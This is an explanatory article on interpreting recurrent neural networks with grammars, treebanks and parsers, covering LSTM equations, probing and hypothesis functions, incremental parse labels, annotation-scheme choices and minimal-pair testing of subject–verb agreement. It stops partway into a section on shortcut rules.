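# Using linguistic resources to interpret recurrent neural networks

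## Recurrent networks, grammars and treebanks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. Such networks were the usual neural models of text until transformers displaced them in the late 2010s. The network learns how to compute these numbers during training, and nobody decides beforehand what each one represents. Researchers who want to know what a trained network has stored therefore need hypotheses to test, and linguistics provides many. A grammar describes how sentences divide into phrases, a parser finds those phrases automatically, and a treebank is a corpus of sentences with syntactic trees that people have written or checked. Researchers can use any of these to label each word of a text with properties that the hidden state might record, such as whether the subject is singular or plural or how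 deeply the word is nested, and then compare the labels with what the network does.

A standard example is the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Princeton University's lecture slides *Constituency Parsing* (2022) credit it to a 2016 paper by Linzen and colleagues on how well recurrent networks learn syntax. The verb has to be plural to agree with "keys", but the noun just before it, "cabinet", is singular. A noun that stands between the subject and verb and differs in number from the subject is called a distractor noun.

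### The recurrent update

At step t the network receives a vector x_t for the current word and combines it with the state left over from the previous step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function f is the same at every step. In the simplest version, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, set out, two matrices of weights do the combining and a third produces the output:

$$h_t = \varphi(U h_{t-1} + W x_t), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(V h_t)$$

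W weights the current word and U weights the previous state. The function φ, often the hyperbolic tangent, squashes each coordinate of the result. Each coordinate of h_t is a unit. V then turns the state into one score z_k for every word k in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

When the network serves as a language model, the k-th of these numbers is the probability that word k comes next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next word. Psycholinguists call this quantity surprisal. Training uses no grammatical labels, so if the state of a trained language model marks plural subjects, it does so because of the statistics of word order in the training text.

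Jurafsky and Martin give two reasons why simple recurrent networks are hard to train on dependencies that span many words. The same units have to support the current prediction and carry information forward for later ones. Training also multiplies the error signal once for each step it passes back through, which tends to shrink it to nothing over long distances.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, addresses both problems with a second vector, the cell state c_t, and with gates that control what enters and leaves it:

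$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(U_c h_{t-1} + W_c x_t)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sigmoid σ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so a gate works as a soft mask. The forget gate f_t sets how much of each coordinate of the old cell state is kept. The add gate i_t (many texts call it the input gate) sets how much of the new candidate content is added. The output gate o_t sets how much of the cell state passes into h_t, where it can affect the prediction.

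An LSTM could store the subject's number in the example sentence in a single coordinate of the cell state. At "keys", the add gate opens and writes a positive value for "plural". Through "to the cabinet", the forget gate stays near 1 and the add gate near 0, so the singular noun doesn't change the value. After "are", the forget gate drops and erases it. Training doesn't require this solution, and a network might spread the same information over hundreds of coordinates.

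An LSTM passes two vectors from step to step, so writers differ over what to call its state. In *LSTMVis*, a visual tool for inspecting recurrent networks, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) call both vectors "hidden states" and report that the cell states were easier to work with. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant with two gates and no separate cell state.

### Grammars, parsers and treebanks

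A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which rewrites one symbol as a string of symbols. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, define it by four components: non-terminal symbols, which stand for kinds of phrase or word; terminal symbols, which are the words themselves; the rules; and a start symbol, S. This small grammar produces the example:

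```
S    → NP VP
NP   → NP PP | Det Noun
VP   → Verb PP
PP   → Prep NP
Det  → the
Noun → keys | cabinet | table
Verb → are
Prep → to | on
```

NP, VP and PP are noun phrase, verb phrase and prepositional phrase, and the bar separates alternatives. Rewriting S until only words remain yields a derivation, and the record of the derivation is a constituency tree. Written with brackets and without the word classes, the tree is:

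```
[S [NP [NP the keys] [PP to [NP the cabinet]]]
   [VP are [PP on [NP the table]]]]
```

The subject is the whole phrase "the keys to the cabinet", whose main noun is "keys"; "cabinet" is inside a prepositional phrase. The grammar does not yet enforce agreement. If "is" were added to its verbs, it would also produce "the keys to the cabinet is on the table". The usual fix is to split the symbols into singular and plural versions. A plural NP can then consist of a plural NP and a PP whose noun is either singular or plural, and a plural NP combines only with a plural VP.

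A dependency tree describes the same sentence by linking words instead of grouping them into phrases. Every word but one attaches to another word, its head, and a label names the relation. For example, "the" attaches to "keys" as its determiner, and "keys" attaches to "are" as its subject. Annotation schemes differ in which words they link. The widely used Universal Dependencies scheme makes "table" the root and attaches both "keys" and "are" to it, so the two words that agree have no direct link. The subject–verb links a researcher looks for in a network therefore depend on the scheme.

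Part-of-speech tags are simpler because each word gets one label. In the tagset of the Penn Treebank, the best-known treebank of English, "keys" is NNS (plural noun), "cabinet" is NN (singular noun) and "are" is VBP (a present-tense verb form other than the third person singular).

A parser takes a sentence and returns its tree. The difficulty is that most sentences have several. "The keys to the cabinet on the table" has two trees under the grammar above, one with the keys on the table and one with the cabinet there. A probabilistic context-free grammar attaches to each rule the probability that its left-hand symbol expands in that way. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Statistical Constituency Parsing*, estimate the probabilities by counting in a treebank:

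$$P(A \to \beta) = \frac{\mathrm{Count}(A \to \beta)}{\mathrm{Count}(A)}$$

The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules in it, and the probability of a sentence is the sum over its trees. Take a treebank that holds only the example sentence. NP expands four times there, once as NP PP and three times as Det Noun, so the two rules get 1/4 and 3/4. Each of the three nouns gets 1/3, each preposition 1/2, and every other rule 1. The sentence has one tree, with probability

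$$\tfrac14 \times \left(\tfrac34\right)^3 \times \left(\tfrac13\right)^3 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

The two trees for "the keys to the cabinet on the table" use the same rules the same number of times, so this grammar gives them the same probability. The general weakness, according to Jurafsky and Martin, is that a rule's probability does not depend on where in the tree the rule applies, and most rules do not take particular words into account. Probabilistic grammars are still useful for studying networks because they also give the probability of the next word after any prefix. A recurrent language model computes the same quantity with its softmax, so a grammar and a network can be compared word by word.

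People usually make a treebank by running a parser over a corpus and having linguists correct the output. The Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank has about 50,000 sentences, according to course slides from Carnegie Mellon University. Its trees reflect decisions that others could have made differently. They are very flat, with separate rules for a verb followed by one prepositional phrase, by two, by three and so on. Jurafsky and Martin report that the treebank contains about 4,500 different rules for verb phrases as a result. A more layered scheme would cover the same strings with a few rules that apply repeatedly. Grammars that generate the same strings with different trees are weakly equivalent, and a network trained on strings without trees gets no evidence about which grammar an annotator prefers.

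### Why the hidden state invites linguistic guesses

The update equation has a consequence that needs no experiment. Everything the network computes after step t depends on the earlier words only through the state at step t. Suppose a network reads "The keys to the cabinet" and, separately, "The key to the cabinet". If its states after "cabinet" were identical, its predictions would be identical from then on. So if it favours "are" after one prefix and "is" after the other, the two states must differ, and the difference must derive from the second word, three steps earlier. (For an LSTM the state here means both vectors, in every layer.)

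A sentence that makes a late word depend on an early one thus gives a reason to look for something in the state, and a grammar gives a list of such dependencies. However, the argument shows only that the two states differ. The difference might be a general mark of plural subjects, which the network would also produce for "dogs" or "senators", or it might be a trace of the particular word "keys". The argument also doesn't show whether the difference lies in one unit or in all of them. Strobelt and colleagues described this situation in 2016, noting that others had shown that recurrent networks can count parentheses and match quotation marks, but that it was unclear whether the networks arrive at phrases or grammar by themselves.

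### Behaviour, decodability and use

Research on the subject asks three questions that are easy to run together.

To test whether a network's behavior is consistent with subject-verb agreement, one can feed it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A single success proves little, since a network that always matched the verb to the first noun would also pass. That network would fail on "Near the keys the cabinet", where the correct verb is "is", so a good test set includes sentences of that kind.

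To test whether the subject's number (singular or plural) can be read from a network's hidden states, researchers record the states over many sentences and train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the number from them. The labels come from a treebank or a parser.

Testing whether the network uses the property requires an intervention. Researchers change the network's state after "cabinet", for instance by moving it towards the states that occur with singular subjects, and check whether the prediction shifts from "are" to "is".

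*Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* trained small networks on strings from a finite-state grammar, which can be drawn as nodes connected by labelled arrows. When a network had a minimal number of hidden units, its activity patterns came to correspond to the grammar's nodes. But a network could recognise the strings perfectly without this correspondence, so correct behaviour does not guarantee that a network's states match the categories of the grammar that produced the data.

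A network does not always use the information that a classifier can recover from its encodings. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass cite a machine translation study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues in which a classifier could recover tense from the network's encoding of a sentence about 90% of the time, but the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. Belinkov and Glass observed that most of the research they surveyed measured correlation between networks and linguistic properties, and that measures of causation were largely missing. This imbalance persists in research on transformers. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that only 19% used interventions.

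### From Elman's networks to state-space models

This line of research begins with Jeffrey Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), which described what became known as the simple recurrent network. In this network, a set of context units copies the previous hidden state and feeds it back in with the next input. In one experiment, Elman joined 200 artificial sentences into a stream of 4,963 letters with no spaces and trained a network to predict the next letter. Its error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, so peaks in the error roughly indicated word boundaries.

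In another experiment, Elman trained a network on 10,000 sentences of two or three words each, using a vocabulary of 29 words. He represented each word as an arbitrary vector that carried no information about its class. After training, he averaged the 150-unit hidden state over all occurrences of each word and clustered the averages by similarity. The clusters separated verbs from nouns and, within the nouns, animates from inanimates and humans from animals. He also reported Tony Plate's warning that the averaging might itself create some of this structure. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same words, so their averages will resemble each other for that reason alone.

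The next step was to train networks on nested sentences. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) wrote a small phrase-structure grammar with relative clauses and a lexicon of 23 items, and trained a network with a main hidden layer of 70 units to predict the next word. The network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when training began with simple sentences and the share of complex ones rose in stages to 75%.

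Elman had no reason to expect single units to correspond to properties of interest, so he analysed the network's states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they vary most. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", two sentences absent from the training data. Along the second principal component, the states for the two sentences differed through the relative clause and converged after the main verb, when the subject's number no longer matters. Other components separated clauses by depth of embedding, but this encoding degraded after about three levels.

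These plots show that an observer can read a property from the network's state, and that the property's timing is consistent with a functional role. They do not show that the difference along the second component caused the choice of verb. Elman noted that the state also contained information the task did not require. The network gave successive relative clauses different states even where treating them alike would have allowed equally good predictions.

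From about 2015, researchers studied the same questions in LSTMs trained on real text, using treebanks and parsers in place of Elman's hand-written grammar. By 2018 the field had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, report that it drew 75 submissions and more than 600 attendees. Giulianelli and colleagues won its best-paper award for decoding whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from a language model's states, then altering those states to correct the model's errors.

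By then researchers were turning to transformers, which Graichen and colleagues call the dominant type of language model as of 2026. A transformer keeps a separate representation of each earlier word and can use all of them at every step, so no single vector has to hold all the information needed for later words. The argument from the update equation therefore does not directly apply to transformers.

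Recurrence has meanwhile returned in state-space and linear recurrent models such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. Their state stays the same size however long the text grows. As in earlier recurrent networks, later predictions in a purely recurrent model of this kind cannot recover information that the state has lost. Some designs alternate recurrent layers with transformer-style attention layers. In these hybrids, the grammatical number of "keys" may reach the verb through either type of layer, so failure to find it in the recurrent state would not show that the network lacks it.

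## Turning parses, annotations and automata into hypotheses

A treebank describes "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" with a tree. A recurrent network that reads the sentence produces nine activation values for each unit, one after every word. The tree has no such value at each word, so a researcher who wants to compare it with a unit's activity first has to turn it into a sequence. There are several ways to do this, and each amounts to a different hypothesis about what the unit tracks.

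### One number per symbol

Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, gave the conversion a general form. Their program, also called DeepBase, searches a trained network for units whose activity follows a property that the user specifies. Let d be an input of n symbols, which may be characters or words. Each unit produces one activity value per symbol, and the user supplies a hypothesis function h that also returns one number per symbol:

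$$u(d) = (u_1, \dots, u_n), \qquad h(d) = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$$

The numbers in h(d) represent how the unit would behave if it tracked the property. Suppose the hypothesis is that a unit detects the keyword SELECT in database queries. Then h returns 1 on each letter of the keyword and 0 elsewhere, so the 15-character query `SELECT 1 FROM a` gives 111111000000000. The values can also be other integers or fractions. If the hypothesis were that the unit counts characters, h would return 1, 2, 3 and so on.

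Formally, the two sequences only need to have the same length, so h can be a single line of code or run a whole parser. A statistical measure then gives an affinity score for how closely the activity of a unit or group of units follows h over a test set. The measure might be a correlation for one unit, or, for a group, the accuracy of a classifier that predicts h from all the units together. Sellam and colleagues leave the choice of h to the user and call developing good hypothesis functions an open area of research.

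### Spans, signals and depths

Their worked example is the string `((1+2))`, which has seven characters and two nested pairs of brackets. Each pair is a node in the parse tree. A node can become a span, which is 1 on every character the node covers, or a signal, which is 1 only on the node's first and last characters. Adding the two spans gives the nesting depth.

| | ( | ( | 1 | + | 2 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
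| Outer span | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inner span | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nesting depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Outer signal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inner signal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A unit that matches a span stays active throughout the phrase, as one would expect of a memory, whereas a unit that matches a signal reacts to boundaries and might store nothing between them.

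The table also shows that one string can establish little. The outer span is constant, so nothing can correlate with it. The depth is the inner span plus 1 at every position, so a unit that counted brackets and a unit that only marked the inside of the inner pair would get the same correlation. Distinguishing these units requires strings with more levels of nesting, or with material outside the brackets.

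Closing brackets cause a less obvious problem. The depth sequence counts a closing bracket as part of the phrase it closes, but the network's state after that bracket might show that the phrase is over. A unit that held the exact number of brackets still open would produce 1222210, which has a correlation of only about 0.81 with 1222221. A perfect counter would therefore look imperfect because of how the depth sequence treats closing brackets.

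The same conversions apply to types of node. For a model that completes database queries, Sellam and colleagues built a span and a signal for every non-terminal symbol in an SQL grammar, which gave 190 hypotheses. The conversions also work for English. The first two rows below come from the noun phrases in the previous section's tree of the example sentence, and the other rows come from annotations of single words.

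| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | are | on | the | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun-phrase span | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noun-phrase depth | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tag NNS (plural noun) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural subject, verb still to come | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An annotation such as a part-of-speech tag is a category, and numbering the categories would impose a meaningless order. The usual solution is to define one function per tag, which returns 1 where the tag applies and 0 elsewhere. But a tag describes only the word it belongs to. For agreement, the network must carry the grammatical number of "keys" across three words to the verb. A unit that did so would match the last row of the table but correlate only moderately with the tag. The last row is harder to construct because it combines the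 noun's tag with the link between subject and verb.

### Automata and running parsers

A finite-state machine is easier to convert because it already moves through its states one symbol at a time. In an earlier short paper, *I Like the Way You Think!*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues trained an LSTM with four hidden units to evaluate Boolean expressions such as `XXX1|0&1&1`. Here X is padding, | means "or", & means "and", and the operators apply strictly from left to right. The researchers wrote several machines by hand that could solve the task.

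Three states are enough. In state T the expression is true so far and in state F it is false. In state U the next digit alone decides. Padding leaves the machine in U, after which a 1 leads to T and a 0 to F. From T, "or" and any digit after it change nothing, because true-or-anything is true, while "and" leads back to U. F is the mirror image: "and" changes nothing and "or" leads back to U. On the example the machine passes through

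```
Input   X X X 1 | 0 & 1 & 1
State   U U U T T T U T U T
```

and ends in T, which is correct. As with tags, each state becomes its own function. The one for T is 0001110101. For the best of the hand-written machines, a classifier recovered the current state from the network's four units more than 99% of the time. That fits the view that the network works like the machine.

Any program that processes its input in order can supply hypotheses in this way, because its variables have values after each symbol. Sellam and colleagues give the example of a shift-reduce parser. Such a parser pushes each symbol onto a stack, and whenever the top of the stack matches the right-hand side of a grammar rule, it can replace those items with the symbol on the left. Take a grammar with the rules E → ( E ), E → N + N, N → 1 and N → 2. On `((1+2))` the parser proceeds as follows:

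| Symbol read | Stack after the push | Stack after replacements | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | ( | 1 |
| ( | ( ( | ( ( | 2 |
| 1 | ( ( 1 | ( ( N | 3 |
| + | ( ( N + | ( ( N + | 4 |
| 2 | ( ( N + 2 | ( ( E | 5 |
| ) | ( ( E ) | ( E | 4 |
| ) | ( E ) | E | 3 |

The largest stack size at each symbol gives the sequence 1234543. Another function could record whether the parser applied the rule for brackets after each symbol, which gives 0000011. Neither resembles the nesting depth, 1222221, although all three describe the same analysis of the same string. Depth depends only on the tree, but stack size also depends on the parser's procedure, and a parser that built the tree from the top down would have a different stack. A match with stack size would therefore support a more specific claim than a match with depth, namely that the network holds unfinished material in roughly the order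 this parser does.

### Aligning labels with what the network reads

Treebanks label words, but many networks take characters or subwords, the word fragments that a tokenizer produces, as input. Researchers therefore have to decide which of the network's steps gets each word's label.

Suppose a character-level network reads "keys". Labelling all four letters "plural noun" gives "k" a label that the input doesn't yet support, because "k" could also begin "kept". Labelling only the last letter is safer. Waiting for the following space is safer still, because a word can continue after its letters already spell a complete word, as "keys" does after "key".

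Researchers have derived word vectors from subwords in at least three ways. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, used the vector of each word's first subword. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, averaged the vectors of all its subwords. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, also had to account for special symbols and spaces in the Penn Treebank that ordinary text lacks. They gave their models natural sentences, found which characters each subword covered, and matched these to the treebank's characters with an alignment that minimises insertions, deletions and substitutions. They then represented each treebank word as a weighted average of the subword vectors that fell within it.

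All three papers studied transformers. In BERT, the model Kuznetsov and Gurevych used, every position has access to the whole sentence, so the first subword's vector can reflect the rest of the word. In a left-to-right recurrent network, the state after the first subword contains no information about the later ones, and averaging the subword states mixes those from before and after the word was complete. The state after the last subword is therefore the natural choice.

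The labels may be wrong. Most text has no hand-checked ("gold") annotation, so researchers label it with an automatic tagger or parser. The parsers that Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained for 13 languages in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* attached about one word in ten to the wrong head on average. Random errors would mainly lower the score that a perfect unit could reach, but systematic errors can be more misleading. If a parser tends to attach a phrase to the nearest noun, a unit that only follows the nearest noun will agree with the parser's labels and appear to track syntax. Gold annotation would reveal the difference in the sentences that the parser gets wrong. Artificial data also avoids most of the problem. Sellam and colleagues, for example, sampled their SQL queries from a grammar and parsed them with the same grammar.

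### Labels that depend on words to come

In "The old man the boats", "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb, meaning to crew a ship. A parser that sees the whole sentence can label "man" as a verb, but someone reading left to right has no reason to do so on reaching that word, since "The old man" is usually a noun phrase, as in "The old man fed the cat".

A function for "this word is a verb" computed from the full parses returns 00100 for the first sentence and 000100 for the second. The two labels for "man" differ. But the network has received the same three words in both cases, so by the update equation its state is the same. No unit can match both labels, and neither can any classifier that takes the state as its input. In general, if p is the prefix that the network has read and y is the label, then the accuracy of any such classifier on that prefix is at most

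$$\max_y P(y \mid p)$$

where the probability is the label's frequency among the sentences that begin with p. A network with a perfect knowledge of English would still fall short of full accuracy, and a researcher might take the shortfall for a gap in its syntax.

Sentences like this one are rare, but the same problem arises in ordinary text. In the table above, "The keys" has noun-phrase depths 2 and 2, because the tree places it inside the larger noun phrase "the keys to the cabinet". In "The keys are on the table", the same two words have depths 1 and 1. A reader who has seen only "The keys" can't tell which depths are correct. Noun phrases with and without a following prepositional phrase are both common, so the maximum accuracy for this hypothesis is far below 100%.

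One way out is to compute the label from the prefix alone. A probabilistic grammar makes this possible because it assigns a probability to every tree. For the third word of the example, sum the probabilities of all trees whose sentences begin with "The old man" and in which "man" is a verb, and divide by the sum over all trees whose sentences begin that way:

$$h_3 = \frac{\sum_{T:\ \text{man is a verb}} P(T)}{\sum_{T} P(T)}$$

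The result is the same small number in both sentences. A second function can give the updated probability for "man" at each later word. After "The old man the", this probability should rise, though not to 1, because the sentence might continue "boys helped has left".

A shift-reduce parser can also supply hypotheses, since its stack holds the incomplete tree after each word. Eisape and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* to study language models that predict each word from the preceding ones. Their parser builds dependency trees with three actions: generate the next word, attach the second item on the stack to the top one, or attach the top item to the second. Their probes assign probabilities to whole sequences of actions given the model's vectors for the prefix, so an ambiguous prefix can have several analyses at once.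 *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reuses the action probes on a small transformer, Pythia-70m.

The stack is free of later information only if the parser chose its actions without that information. If a researcher reconstructs the actions from the finished gold tree, the stack can reflect words that come later. In "The old man the boats", "The" depends on "old", and the parser has to attach it before generating "man", which leaves one word on the stack. In "The old man fed the cat", "The" depends on "man" and can't be attached yet, so the stack holds two words at the same point. The stack size therefore differs after "old", one word before the sentence becomes misleading. Labels based on these stacks look incremental but can contain later information, just as labels from the full parse can.

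Labels based only on the prefix are less accurate. The review *Incremental Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes an experiment by Hassan and colleagues with a parser that kept only its best analysis at each step. When it could no longer look ahead, its accuracy fell from 86% to 56% because it often committed to structures that the rest of the sentence ruled out. The remedies are to keep several analyses (a beam) or to delay the decision. The gap remains in newer architectures too. In *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing*, Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023) found that their strictly left-to-right parsers lagged considerably behind parsers that read in both directions.

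Part of a left-to-right parser's disadvantage is unavoidable. *Measuring efficiency in high-accuracy, broad-coverage statistical parsing* points out that a parser with the whole sentence can use the main verb to judge what the subject is likely to be. A left-to-right parser has usually not reached the verb by then. The left-to-right parser in that paper's comparison also uses the next word to rank its partial analyses, so a parser described as "left-to-right" may not base its labels on the prefix alone. A comparison with a recurrent network needs the stricter definition in *From Partial to Strictly Incremental Constituent Parsing* (2024), in which every component works from left to right and adds each word to the partial tree as it arrives.

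The better label depends on the network. ELMo, a 2018 language model, combines LSTMs that run in both directions, so its vector for "man" can reflect "the boats", and a label from the full parse is fair. For a one-directional network, full-parse labels are still usable at points where the prefix already determines the label, such as the end of a sentence.

### The choice of grammatical theory

Even flawless annotation follows one theory of grammar among several. Universal Dependencies (UD), as noted earlier, makes "table" the root of the example sentence. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more prominence to function words. It makes "are" the root, attaches "keys" directly to it, and treats each preposition as the head of its noun. A natural hypothesis function is each word's distance from the root, counted in links:

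| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | are | on | the | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SUD | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The two rows have a correlation of about 0.50, so a unit that followed one scheme perfectly would appear to follow syntactic depth only loosely if measured by the other.

Kulmizev and colleagues compared UD and SUD using treebanks of 13 languages annotated in both schemes and two models, ELMo and a multilingual version of BERT. They trained structural probes, which are linear maps that transform the vectors of two words so that the squared distance between them approximates the number of links between the words in the tree. A second map estimated each word's distance from the root, and an algorithm combined the two into a tree. The trees matched UD better than SUD for most languages. With BERT, the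 share of correctly attached words was 3 percentage points higher for UD in the seventh layer and 4 points higher in a weighted average of layers. The difference exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. For Basque, Finnish and Turkish, the trees either showed no overall advantage for UD or matched SUD better. UD's advantage was also statistically significant in ELMo's weighted average. This comparison is the most relevant to recurrent networks because ELMo is one, although its probes were less accurate throughout.

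The UD advantage is not enough to conclude that these models organise sentences in the way UD does. SUD trees are taller, with an average height of 5.9 links against 4.2 for UD, and across languages the increase in height from UD to SUD correlated with the UD advantage (0.82). Taller trees do not seem harder to parse in general, since parsers that Kulmizev and colleagues trained in the ordinary way did about equally well on both schemes (89.9% against 89.6%). The difficulty appears when a linear map has to recover the tree's distances from the models' vectors. It could stem from how the models encode syntax or from the kind of map, and Kulmizev and colleagues wanted the result checked with methods other than probes.

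Kuznetsov and Gurevych found that the annotation scheme can also change where in a model the information appears to be. They studied semantic roles, the labels for who did what to whom. In "John gave Mary a book", John is the agent, Mary the recipient and the book the theme. Three English resources divide up the roles differently. PropBank uses a few numbered roles and stays close to syntax. VerbNet has about 30 general roles and groups verbs into classes. FrameNet defines separate roles for each type of situation, such as "Buyer" and "Seller" for a purchase. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's English data had 5 PropBank labels, 23 VerbNet labels and 189 FrameNet labels. Because the same text was annotated with all three, they could change the labels and keep everything else fixed.

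They trained classifiers on multilingual BERT, a transformer, and let each classifier learn how much weight to give each layer. The PropBank classifier for the verb's vector relied on the same layers as a classifier for dependency relations. The VerbNet and FrameNet classifiers relied on lower layers, the ones most useful for identifying the word itself. A researcher with only PropBank would have concluded that role information about the verb is in the same layers as syntax. The choice of annotation scheme made little difference for the participants' vectors.

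On the German data, however, the PropBank classifier behaved like the other two. German PropBank uses numbered labels like the English one, but its makers converted it from a FrameNet-annotated corpus, and its numbers are consistent only within a FrameNet situation type. Resources with the same name can therefore represent different hypotheses.

A single score for a whole scheme also hides large differences between its relations. Vigneaux and colleagues measured the accuracy of structural probes separately for each relation in five transformers. Links to passive auxiliaries were among the easiest to recover, and links between a main clause and an adverbial clause were among the hardest. Much of the variation depended on the distance between the related words and the variety of head words. Two schemes may therefore get different scores only because one has a larger share of short, predictable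 links.

Chen and Chin asked whether models represent distinctions that UD leaves out. They took theirs from the Minimalist Program, Noam Chomsky's framework for generative grammar, in which the grammar builds a sentence in phases. Once a phase is complete, most of its content is closed to further operations. The test used 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
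- What did she think he ate?

In the UD-style analysis that Chen and Chin assume, the lower subject ("him" or "he") is one link from the lower verb in all three questions. They trained structural probes on a UD treebank and used them to measure the distance between the two words in 13 transformer language models. Compared with the "see" question, the distance was longer in the "expect" question and shorter in the "think" question. This held in all 13 models at a majority of layers, with differences of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a baseline of 2 to 3. The extra word "to" might explain the increase but cannot explain the decrease.

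Their own explanation is that words inside the same completed phase have more similar vectors. This is an added assumption, because phase theory describes grammatical operations and does not cover vectors. The explanation also needs an assumption about which of two opposing effects is stronger. In the "think" question, a phase boundary separates the two words, which should make their vectors less similar, but a larger phase encloses both, which should make them more similar. The theory does not predict which effect is stronger, so Chen and Chin infer it from the result. They present phases as one possible account.

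A simpler possible explanation is the annotation. Chen and Chin note that "expect him to eat" can also be analysed with the pronoun attached to "expect", which puts it further from "eat". If the probe's training treebank analyses both "expect him to eat" and "see him eat" this way, "him" is two links from "eat" in those questions, while "he" is one link from "ate" in the "think" question. The shorter distance in the "think" question would then follow from UD, and the word "to" could account for the rest. Chen and Chin checked the distances and found them constant for the two words in 98.8% of the sets, but they used an automatic parser with an older, Stanford-style scheme, on the grounds that the two schemes agree about the relevant links.

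Their two further controls do not rule out this rival explanation. One used "expect" in both "expect he ate" and "expect him to eat". The distance was again longer in the second, but the two analyses of the pronoun would differ there too. The other control replaced the model's internal vector for the main verb with one from a different type of question, which changed the distances as predicted in 8 of the 13 models. The main verb also helps to determine where a dependency tree attaches the pronoun, so the rival explanation predicts a similar change. Checking how the training treebank annotates such sentences would greatly help to decide between the two explanations.

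## Checking whether the network's predictions follow the grammar

Researchers usually test whether a network's predictions follow the grammar before they probe its states. For example, one hypothesis function in the previous section marked a plural subject whose verb is still to come, a feature that would help a network choose "are" over "is". If a network cannot make this choice, a probe might still find the subject's number in its states, since plural nouns also affect other words, but the result would have no bearing on agreement.

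Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's overall quality, is a poor guide to whether its predictions follow the grammar. It is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word in bits, so lower is better. Most words in ordinary text depend on their neighbours and on the topic, and few verbs come after a misleading noun, so errors on those verbs have little effect on the average. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, cite a comparison by Tran and colleagues in which a network without recurrence had somewhat better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization* (2020) treats targeted tests of grammar as a complement to perplexity.

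### Scoring a minimal pair

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". Suppose that after "cabinet" a network gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" a probability of 0.03 (all the numbers in this example are invented). The surprisals are

$$-\log_2 0.06 \approx 4.06 \text{ bits}, \qquad -\log_2 0.03 \approx 5.06 \text{ bits}$$

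The network passes because the correct verb has the higher probability or, equivalently, the lower surprisal. The result doesn't depend on both probabilities being low or on whether "were" has a higher one, as it might. Accuracy is the share of pairs the network passes, and guessing gives 50%.

The other method compares the probabilities of the two whole sentences. The words before the verb are identical, so their probabilities cancel out, but the words after the verb can affect the result. Suppose the network gives "on the table" a probability of 0.02 after "are" and 0.05 after "is". The products are 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0012 for "are" and 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 for "is", so the network now fails on the same pair.

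Whole-sentence scoring is still necessary when the two sentences differ before the point where one becomes ungrammatical. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not, because "ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that needs a negative expression such as "no". The two sentences differ only in their first word, but the error doesn't appear until "ever".

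### Rules that work without a tree

Several shortcuts would let a network pass many pairs without anything like a parse, including the one mentioned earlier, matching the verb to the first noun. The table shows the verb that this rule and two others would give, with errors in bold.

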